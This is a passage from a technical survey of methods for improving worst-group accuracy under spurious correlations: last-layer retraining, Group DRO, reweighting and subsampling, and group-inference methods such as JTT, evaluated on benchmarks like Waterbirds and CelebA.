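Errors are an imperfect substitute for group labels on CelebA. Blond men have the lowest accuracy, but the group with the second-lowest accuracy is about 14 times as large and receives much of the extra weight. When Qiu and colleagues used the true groups to balance the weights, the same held-out images gave a worst-group accuracy of up to 86%. They also trained a small network to find the best possible weights from the class labels and the ERM predictions, but it could not balance the groups because the predictions don't contain enough information to identify blond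 men.

AFR still uses group labels to choose $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the length of training. On Waterbirds, choosing these settings with only five labelled validation images gave almost the full improvement. DFR overfitted when it had only those five images and did worse than ERM. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR once more labels were available.

### Retraining with few annotations

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar tested how much of DFR's benefit remains without group labels. Their simplest method retrains the last layer on the two classes in equal proportion, regardless of background. Retraining on half of the validation set gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.6% on Waterbirds, against 92.4% for their version of DFR. The results are close because the Waterbirds validation set already splits each class evenly between backgrounds.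 On CelebA, where the validation set is as unbalanced as the training set, class balancing reached only 73.7%, against 87.0% for DFR.

They also varied the number of worst-group examples while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Averaged over two image and two text datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples produced 67% of the improvement over ERM. Retraining seems to need some minority examples but not perfectly balanced groups. On Waterbirds, the results were unreliable below about 20%, where fewer than ten worst-group images remained.

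Another experiment used no group labels, even to choose settings. The researchers trained a network on 95% of the data and refitted its last layer on the remaining 5%, with balanced classes in both stages. Compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on three of the four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. It lowered accuracy on the fourth, a text dataset where ERM still benefited noticeably from more data.

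LaBonte and colleagues call this gain unexplained, because the two parts of the data are equally unbalanced. A plausible reason is that the network has not memorised the held-out images, so the features of their rare examples still resemble those of new rare examples. That would fit the CelebA comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. It seems less able to explain the whole gain on Waterbirds, where 5% of the training set contains about three waterbirds on land.

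Their last method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), reduces the need for class labels as well. It compares the final network with a copy saved early in training and picks the held-out images on which the two networks' predicted probabilities differ most. People label only those images, as few as 20, and the method adjusts the existing last layer on them instead of fitting a new one. The idea is that the early copy has learned mainly simple patterns, so the two networks disagree on images that don't fit those patterns.

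SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. Picking the images at random gave 91.1% and 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs on CelebA. The evidence that choosing images by disagreement works better than choosing them at random is therefore weak on these two datasets. Random picks also did better on CelebA than class-balanced retraining on the full held-out set, which suggests that some of SELF's advantage comes from adjusting the old layer gently. SELF also used a small set of group labels to choose its settings.

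### HSFM

The methods so far select or reweight real images. Hard-set-guided feature-space meta-learning (*HSFM*; Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the feature extractor frozen, but alters the features on which the last layer trains.

It starts with a class-balanced sample of training images, the support set $S$, and stores each image's feature list $h_i$. It also builds a hard set $Q$ from the validation images with the highest loss in each class. The method then works in two nested loops. The inner loop trains the last layer for a few steps on the stored features, reducing

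$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \ell(W h_i + b,\; y_i),$$

and arrives at new parameters $W'$ and $b'$. The outer loop measures how well this new layer does on the unaltered features $q_j$ of the hard images, and moves all the stored features, together written $H$, in the direction that would have made it do better:

$$H \leftarrow H - \eta\, \nabla_H\, \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j \in Q} \ell(W' q_j + b',\; y_j).$$

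Here $\eta$ is the step size. Since $W'$ and $b'$ depend on $H$, the gradient passes back through the inner training steps. The method updates the last layer on the altered features, picks a new hard set and starts again.

If the hardest waterbirds are those on land, for example, the outer loop should shift the training features so that a layer fitted to them depends less on the land. The procedure needs no background labels and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that it also matches or beats ERM on datasets of closely related categories, such as car models, where DFR did not achieve the same improvement.

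High loss is an imperfect sign of a misleading background because mislabelled images also have high loss. Waterbirds contains landbirds labelled as waterbirds, so the outer loop may partly fit wrong labels. Half the images in the standard Waterbirds validation set (599 of 1,199) are also minority images, which makes hard images much easier to find than in a random sample of the training data.

### Tasks where a new last layer is not enough

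A new last layer can only use what the features already contain. The clearest example for background reliance is Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining fell from 92.9% to 53.9% without ImageNet pretraining. Retraining the last layer on balanced data could not make up for features learned from such a small dataset alone.

Pretraining on everyday photographs may also be a poor fit for other kinds of image. Izmailov and colleagues tested satellite images showing 62 types of building and land use, with regions of the world as the groups. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy in the worst region from 31% to 42%, and their best network reached 50.6%. Part of the gain from retraining may come from the dates of the images, because those used for retraining were from the same years as the test images, while the original training images were older.

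On chest X-rays, where the spurious feature for a collapsed lung is the drain used to treat it, retraining the last layer raised the worst-group AUC from 0.69 to 0.72. (AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) Izmailov and colleagues suspect that the original last layer already weighted the features properly. The remaining errors would then come from features that describe the disease poorly, and fixing them would require training more than the last layer.

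The result is similar for texture, even in a network with plenty of pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues used images whose shape suggests one object and whose surface texture suggests another. When an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose one of these two objects, it chose the one suggested by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The old features contained some information about shape, but much less than a network can learn from images that require it.

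## What works when every training image has a group label?

If every training image has a group label, an engineer can count the images in each group and correct the imbalance during training. The simplest ways are to give images from rare groups more weight or to discard some from common groups. Group DRO instead updates the weights throughout training, giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

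### Weighting and subsampling

Inverse-frequency weighting, or upweighting, multiplies each image's loss by a number proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the size of the image's group. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds they work out as follows:

| Group | Training images | Relative weight | Images left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.0 | 56 (1.6%) |
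| Landbirds on water | 184 | 19.0 | 56 (30%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 62.5 | 56 (100%) |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.3 | 56 (5.3%) |

Each image of a waterbird on land gets about 62 times the weight of an image of a landbird on land. Each group then has a quarter of the total weight, so the background no longer predicts the bird in the weighted data. Sagawa and colleagues achieved the same balance by drawing training images from each group with equal probability. Over 4,795 draws, each image of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times on average, and each image of a landbird on land about 0.3 times.

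Subsampling keeps 224 of the 4,795 images. It removes the correlation too, and makes a pass through the data about 21 times shorter, but it throws away 98% of the landbirds on land.

### Why weights lose their effect at zero training loss

A weighted objective has the form $\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$. If a network has zero loss on every group, the sum is zero for any choice of weights, so changing the weights does not favour one such network over another. A ResNet-50 is large enough to get very close to zero training loss on Waterbirds.

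Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep a little influence. As with gradient starvation, though, an image has less effect on training as the network becomes more confident about it. For an image with weight $w$ and margin $m$, the gradient with respect to the score has size

$$\frac{w}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At a margin of zero, the gradient is 31 for a waterbird on land and 0.5 for a landbird on land. Once the waterbird's margin reaches 10, its gradient is only 0.003. For images that the network already classifies confidently, a weight of 62.5 has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\ln 62.5 \approx 4.1$. That amount stays fixed while the margins keep growing, so it matters less as training continues.

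The max-margin argument showed why subsampling can work in linear models where weights fail. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason subsampling can help these models, which applies when features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group then contains more extreme examples, and these can determine where the boundary goes. The paper proves that equalising the group sizes lowers worst-group error in this case.

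In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi and colleagues found a similar contrast in deep networks. They first searched over many training settings, then considered only those with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping. Averaged over two image and two text datasets, this restriction lowered worst-group accuracy by 12 points for group-weighted sampling but by only 1.5 points for subsampling.

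On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues' best network with group-weighted sampling trained for only about three passes through the data. They point out that weighted sampling resembles subsampling when training stops this early. In three passes, each image of a waterbird on land is drawn about 64 times, while about 36% of the images of landbirds on land are never drawn.

### How Group DRO works

Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

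$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

On the right, $q$ is a set of group weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the sum is an average of the group losses, and an average is largest when all the weight is on the largest loss. ERM fixes the weights at each group's share of the training data, and inverse-frequency weighting fixes them at a quarter each. Group DRO changes them during training, in alternation with the network's parameters:

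1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an image from it.
2. Compute the image's loss $\ell$ and multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate.

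In practice, Sagawa and colleagues used batches of images rather than one image at a time. According to their slides for the paper, their ERM network misclassified 0.4% of landbirds on land, 21% of landbirds on water, 40% of waterbirds on land and 5% of waterbirds on water. Suppose that the groups' losses rank in the same order as these error rates, that every group starts with a weight of 0.25, that $\eta_q = 0.5$, and that the algorithm draws each group once. For simplicity, suppose also that the network's parameters stay fixed.

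| Group | Loss | Multiplier $e^{0.5\ell}$ | 0.25 × multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.05 | 1.025 | 0.256 | 0.20 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.6 | 1.350 | 0.337 | 0.26 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 1.822 | 0.456 | 0.35 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.1 | 1.051 | 0.263 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 1.312, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights. A waterbird on land now moves the parameters about 1.8 times as far as a landbird on land with a gradient of the same size. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, waterbirds on land would have 95% of the weight. In real training their loss should fall as their weight rises, and the weight then shifts towards whichever group has the highest loss.

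An earlier algorithm for Group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual update adds less than 5% to the training time. They proved it converges when the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters. After $T$ steps, the expected gap between its worst-group loss and the best possible one is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps. The proof doesn't cover a ResNet-50, because its loss is not convex.

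### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

Group DRO has the same weakness as fixed weights. If a network trained by ERM has zero training loss on every group, its highest group loss is also zero, so it already minimises the Group DRO objective. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tested Group DRO with stronger regularisation, meaning changes that stop the network from fitting every training image.

| Group DRO training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
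|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 76.9% | 97.4% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Strong weight penalty | 84.6% | 96.6% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Stopped after one pass | 86.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| Strong penalty and group-size adjustment | 90.5% | 93.7% | 87.8% | 93.4% |

On CelebA, Group DRO and ERM with standard settings both classified nearly all the training images correctly but had only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. A strong penalty raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%.

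The Waterbirds result doesn't fit this account as well. Group DRO with standard settings scored 17 points higher than ERM's 60.0%, even though both networks had fitted every training image. Group DRO's changing weights may have led the network to a different solution before the losses became tiny. But each figure is a single score, so part of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

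Under the same strong penalty, ERM largely failed to fit the waterbirds on land, and its worst-group test accuracy was 21.3%. Group DRO keeps raising the weight on these images until their loss falls. Its worst-group training accuracy was 97.5%, and the penalty limited the drop on test images, so it kept most of that accuracy.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding an estimate of the expected rise in loss:

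$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

The constant $C$ sets the size of the correction. The square root comes from standard theory, in which bounds on the difference between training and test loss shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $C = 2$, which gave the best worst-group validation accuracy, the added terms are:

| Group | Training images | $2/\sqrt{n_g}$ |
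|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.03 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.15 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.27 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.06 |

If the adjusted losses of the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and the largest group (landbirds on land) are equal, the smallest group's training loss is about 0.23 lower. The adjustment therefore makes the model fit more closely the group whose accuracy drops most on new images. With $C = 4$ the adjustment was too large, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

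The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds but by only 1.1 points on CelebA, where the differences between groups were already smaller. It would have no effect under ERM, because the added terms don't depend on the parameters and so only add a constant to the average loss. When training minimises the maximum loss over groups, the terms can change which group counts as the worst.

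### Can fixed weights match Group DRO?

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, upweighting and Group DRO after tuning the weight penalty and training length for each, choosing the settings with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. On MultiNLI, the text dataset in the comparison, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "never".

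| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Upweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, upweighting provides most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy over ERM. Group DRO adds another 3.4 points, which is about twice the sampling error of the difference if the two errors are independent. The evidence is weaker on CelebA, where only 180 test images show blond men. Group DRO also had an extra setting to tune, the constant $C$. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.5%, compared with 95.1% for upweighting and 97.0% for ERM.

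The result is much clearer on MultiNLI, where upweighting did slightly worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues think the weights overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Weights based on group size don't reflect how hard a group is to fit, whereas Group DRO adjusts its weights according to the groups' losses.

Other fixed weights might do better. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weighting always has the Group DRO solution among its minimisers. For non-convex losses they gave a counterexample with two training examples and a single parameter, in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6 but any fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. A simple set of losses with these properties is:

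| Parameter value | Loss on example 1 | Loss on example 2 | Worst loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $w_2$ |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $\theta_2$ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | $w_1$ |

Group DRO selects $\theta^*$. The weights add to 1, so the smaller is at most 0.5, and either $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$ always has a lower weighted loss than $\theta^*$. This can't happen with a convex loss, because both group losses would be at most 0.5 halfway between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

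The counterexample concerns the global minimum of each objective, and training a ResNet-50 may not reach it with either method. It proves that good fixed weights need not exist, but gives little evidence of how often this matters for real networks. Even when such weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem.

### Does simple balancing do as well?

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT, a pretrained language model, on the text datasets. One text dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and its spurious feature is the mention of gender, race or religion. As before, they chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy.

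| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Group-weighted sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The three methods that use group labels in training differed significantly only on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, Group DRO's score had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over the five runs, so subsampling's 2-point lead is weak evidence that it is better. Idrissi and colleagues describe Group DRO without the adjustment for group size, which may partly explain why it scored 87.1% rather than the 91.4% reported in the earlier comparison.

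Subsampling was also the fastest method, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for Group DRO. It was more stable in long training too, whereas Group DRO and weighted sampling tended to peak early and then lose worst-group accuracy. Subsampling is a sensible first choice for a task like Waterbirds.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its spurious feature appears in few examples. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so even a network that uses these words has to learn much else to do well. Subsampling keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and losing that much data may hurt more than removing the correlation helps. Group DRO can reduce the network's reliance on negation without discarding data.

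ERM scored 85.5% on Waterbirds here, compared with the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues found after a narrower search. Group labels in training therefore added at most 3.6 points to well-tuned ERM on this dataset.

### When balancing does harm

Balancing only the classes is a common substitute for balancing the groups. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues showed that class balancing can lower worst-group accuracy, depending on which classes contain the small groups.

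On Waterbirds, cutting landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves 1,113 of each. A random cut keeps about 1,057 landbirds on land and only 56 on water, down from 184. In both classes, 95% of the birds still match their background, so the cut discards most of the useful landbirds, those on water, without weakening the correlation with background in either class. This lowered worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues had found the same with ResNet-50, where worst-group accuracy fell from 85.5% with ERM to 82.4% with class subsampling.

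The only very small group in CelebA, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. Class subsampling removes images only from the larger class, so it keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%. On CelebA, it worked better than the other class-balancing methods that LaBonte, Hill and colleagues tried.

They also tested the alternatives that keep all the data, drawing the smaller class more often or giving it more weight. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training to about the level without balancing. The researchers believe the network overfits the small group within the smaller class. They trained on CelebA for about three times as long as usual, and well-chosen early stopping seems to prevent the collapse. Most of these experiments used ConvNeXt-V2, a newer convolutional network, but the pattern was similar for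 ResNets.

Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, found that worst-group accuracy dropped sharply during training for ResNet-50 on CelebA and BERT on CivilComments, even when the groups themselves were balanced. This happened with both group-weighted sampling and group-weighted loss. Repeated exposure to the same few images can't fully explain the drop. If every group is equally likely to be sampled, each image of a blond man in CelebA appears about 29 times per pass and each image of a waterbird on land in Waterbirds about 21 times, yet Zhang reports no such drop on Waterbirds.

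LaBonte, Hill and colleagues proposed mixture balancing, a compromise that discards some of the larger class and then draws equally from both classes. On Waterbirds, the best version kept two landbirds for every waterbird and reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.9% from drawing the smaller class more often. This improvement is too small to make the method clearly worthwhile on this dataset.

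Balancing also leaves differences in how the network represents the groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues measured how widely each group's features varied along their direction of greatest variation. Within a class, the minority group's features almost always varied at least as much as the majority group's, even after class balancing. Wider variation may make a group harder for a linear last layer to separate from the other class, but the researchers didn't test whether reducing it would help.

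### SCER

Weighting, subsampling and Group DRO affect the features only indirectly, through the loss. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) added a penalty on the features themselves. Their method, SCER, uses the group labels to compute each group's mean embedding, which is the average of its images' feature lists.

The difference between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives an estimate of how the background affects the features. SCER takes the size of this difference for every feature and averages the result over the two classes, which gives a list $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. It obtains $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ in the same way by comparing the two kinds of bird on the same background. If $w_j$ holds the last-layer weights for class $j$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the penalty for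 that class reduces to

$$\frac{w_j \cdot \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{w_j^\top \Sigma\, w_j}}.$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the class's score over all images. The fraction therefore measures roughly how much a change of background moves the score, compared with how much the score normally varies. Averaging over the classes gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}$, and the same calculation with $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$. SCER minimises

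$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst group}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}},$$

where the two $\lambda$ values set the strength of each term. It thus discourages differences due to the background and rewards differences due to the bird.

Park and colleagues report that SCER, with a pretrained ResNet-50, reaches worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. Their table lists Group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, a figure taken from another study. Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 91.4% on Waterbirds with tuned Group DRO in 2019, so the 12.6-point lead is probably due more to the low baseline than to SCER.

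A test on coloured digits isolates the effect of the penalty better. When colour matched the label in 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% without either feature term, 71.6% with only one of them and 72.8% with both. SCER's advantage over Group DRO was larger when the correlation was stronger, with SCER scoring 56.0% and Group DRO 38.7% at a 99% match. SCER may therefore be most useful when minority images are extremely scarce, though digits with artificial colours are weak evidence about natural backgrounds.

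### What do group labels cost?

Waterbirds needed no extra work to label its groups, because its makers chose every background. For ordinary photographs, someone has to decide which feature might be spurious and then record it for every image. At five seconds per image, labelling a training set the size of Waterbirds would take about 7 hours, and one the size of CelebA about 226 hours. Zhang notes that group labels can also be ambiguous or ethically sensitive. For example, a marsh may count as land or water, and some labels record a person's gender or religion.

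Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as "eyeglasses". Combined with two hair colours, the five attributes made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong penalty.

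Labelling only part of the training set saves less work than it seems to, because a random sample of 500 Waterbirds training images would contain only about six waterbirds on land. Finding more would require labelling many more images or having a way to guess which ones are unusual.

Group labels seem to help more on validation images than on training images. Idrissi and colleagues found that class-weighted sampling, which uses no group labels in training, averaged 76.2% worst-group accuracy over the four datasets. Subsampling to equal groups averaged 78.8% and Group DRO 80.5%, so training labels added about 3 to 4 points. When the validation set had no group labels and settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Someone who can label only about a thousand images should therefore start with the validation set, where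 the labels can also be used to retrain the last layer.

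## What works when the training images have no group labels?

A network that relies on the background is far more likely to misclassify images in which the background contradicts the bird. Its errors therefore give some indication of which images belong to the minority groups. Its features do too, because images with similar backgrounds tend to have similar features. Several methods use these clues to guess the groups and then train a network to do well on all of them. (Automatic feature reweighting also uses errors, but retrains only the last layer.)

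### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed one of the simplest of these methods, JTT:

1. Train an identification network by ERM for $T$ passes through the training images, then stop.
2. Collect the training images that this network misclassifies. They form the error set, $E$.
3. Train a final network by ERM on a training set that contains every image in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other image once.

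The final network therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta),$$

which is ordinary ERM if $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$. On Waterbirds, both networks were pretrained ResNet-50s. After trying a few values of each setting, Liu and colleagues selected $T = 60$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and the same strong weight penalty that Sagawa and colleagues had tested. The identification run has to stop before the network fits the rare images. Sixty passes sounds long for that, but the low learning rate and strong penalty slow the fitting down.

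Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group is in the error set. The approximate numbers of images follow from that:

| Group | Training images | Flagged as errors | Share of group flagged | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 37% | 26% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% | 19% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% | 53% |

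The error set catches seven in eight waterbirds on land, but only about 117 of its 257 images (46%) belong to minority groups.

One of the 49 flagged waterbirds on land might be an albatross in a bamboo forest. It is one of 4,795 images in the identification run, so misclassifying it adds little to the average loss, and after 60 passes the network still predicts "landbird" from the forest.

In the final run, 100 of the roughly 30,200 images in each pass through the data are copies of the albatross, which raises its share of the objective from 0.02% to 0.33%. Waterbirds on land now make up about 4,900 images per pass, compared with 3,900 for landbirds on land, so the forest is weak evidence for a waterbird instead of strong evidence for a landbird. To classify both the albatross and a sparrow in the same forest correctly, the final network has to use the birds or memorise the photographs,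 and the weight penalty makes memorising harder.

JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%. Group DRO, which uses a group label for every training image, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

### Why does such a mixed error set help?

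Liu and colleagues replaced each Waterbirds image in the error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The number of images from each group evidently matters more than which images they are.

The majority-group images in the error set are useful too. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from it, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They also used the real group labels to upweight only minority images, and worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. They attribute this to class imbalance, since JTT partly corrects the shortage of waterbirds by upweighting them on both backgrounds.

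On CelebA, about three-quarters of the error set is blond women, a majority group, and only about a tenth is from minority groups. Much of JTT's improvement there may therefore come from giving the rarer hair colour more weight rather than from finding blond men.

Keeping the error set fixed also seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every 10 passes of the final run, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, against 88.6% when they did so every 50. An older method, CVaR DRO, continually shifts weight to the fraction of images with the highest current loss. It reached only 75.9%, and waterbirds on land never made up more than about 10% of the images it upweighted. A likely reason is that minority images lose their extra weight as soon as the network improves on them, so it can go back to relying on the background.

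### Four other ways to infer the groups

**Learning from failure (LfF)**, which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased. If it gives probability $p$ to the correct class, its loss is

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

whose gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.5$, an image at 90% probability keeps 95% of its usual influence, while an image at 10% keeps only 32%. The biased network thus concentrates on images that it already finds easy, mostly those whose background fits the bird.

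The other network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but gives each image the weight

$$\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's cross-entropy on that image and $\ell_D$ is its own. Suppose the biased network gives the albatross in the forest a 5% chance of being a waterbird, and the other network gives it 40%. The weight is then 0.77. For a landbird on land with probabilities of 99% and 90%, it is 0.09. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, LfF reached 78.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

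**Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL)**, by Creager and colleagues (2021), starts from a trained ERM network and divides the training images into two sets, or environments. It looks for the division that makes the network's confidence least appropriate within each environment. If $L_e(\alpha f)$ is the average loss in environment $e$ after multiplying all the network's scores by $\alpha$, it makes the following penalty as large as possible:

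$$\sum_e \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha} L_e(\alpha f) \Big|_{\alpha=1} \right)^2.$$

To see why this separates the groups, suppose the network has a margin of 2 on the 95% of images whose background matches the class and −2 on the rest. Dividing the images at random into two environments gives a penalty of about 0.04. Putting all the mismatched images in one environment raises the penalty to about 3.2, because higher confidence would raise the loss there and lower it in the other environment. EIIL then trains a new network to do well in both environments, for example with Group DRO.

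Its Waterbirds score is uncertain. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 78.7%, while *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists 87.3%. Both figures come from earlier publications.

**Correct-n-Contrast** changes the features directly. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, first train an ERM network and treat its predictions as guesses about the background. For a waterbird that the network labels "waterbird", they pick other waterbirds that it labels "landbird" as positives, and landbirds that it labels "waterbird" as negatives. A new network then learns to give the bird and its positives similar features, and the bird and its negatives different ones. With features $z$ scaled to length 1, the loss for one positive $z^+$ is

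$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z^+/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{z \cdot z_m^+/\tau} + \sum_n e^{z \cdot z_n^-/\tau}},$$

where the sums run over all the positives and negatives and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar features. The network also trains on ordinary cross-entropy, so that it still learns to name the birds.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, within a class, the gap between worst-group and average loss is at most a multiple of the distance between the groups' features, plus a term that shrinks as the smallest group grows. In Waterbirds, the smallest group has only 56 images, of waterbirds on land, and at 95% confidence that term is 0.73 times the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore guarantees little at this sample size, though it gives a reason to bring the groups' features together. Zhang and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8%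 on CelebA for their method, compared with 81.1% for JTT on CelebA.

**Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA)** uses a few real group labels. According to *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), it trains a network on a small labelled set to predict the groups, uses it to label the training images, and then runs Group DRO with those labels. It therefore doesn't rely on an ERM network's errors to identify the groups. Wang and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA for SSA. DFR, which uses its group labels to refit the last layer, scored 92.9% and 88.3%, so predicting the training groups has no clear advantage over using the labels directly.

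### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, infer the groups from distances between features, without training a second full network. They compute the mean features of each class and flag any image that lies nearer to another class's mean than to its own. In a simple model with a core feature of strength 1 and a spurious feature of strength $B$ that matches the label in a share $\rho$ of images, they proved that this separates the groups perfectly if

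$$B^2(2\rho - 1) > 1.$$

The background has to be only 1.05 times as strong as the bird at a 95% match, and 1.29 times as strong at an 80% match.

Li and colleagues average the means of the flagged and unflagged images, with equal weight, to estimate where the class would be centred if the backgrounds were balanced. They then learn a scale and shift for each feature to move images towards this centre, and train a new classifier. They report that the procedure takes a few minutes and improves worst-group accuracy by more than 20% over ERM.

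Garg and colleagues introduced neural classification trees, which keep the inferred groups as part of the classifier. Training begins with the two bird classes. Images the network classifies correctly go into an "easy" branch of their class, and the others go into a "hard" branch. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and the process can repeat. At test time, the highest-scoring branch gives the class and suggests whether the image is typical.

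After one split on Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land, but they may still contain many majority images. The easy landbird branch received 92.3% of landbirds on land. At the training proportions, the hard landbird branch would therefore contain about 269 landbirds on land and 151 on water. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this problem can arise when one class is much larger than the other.

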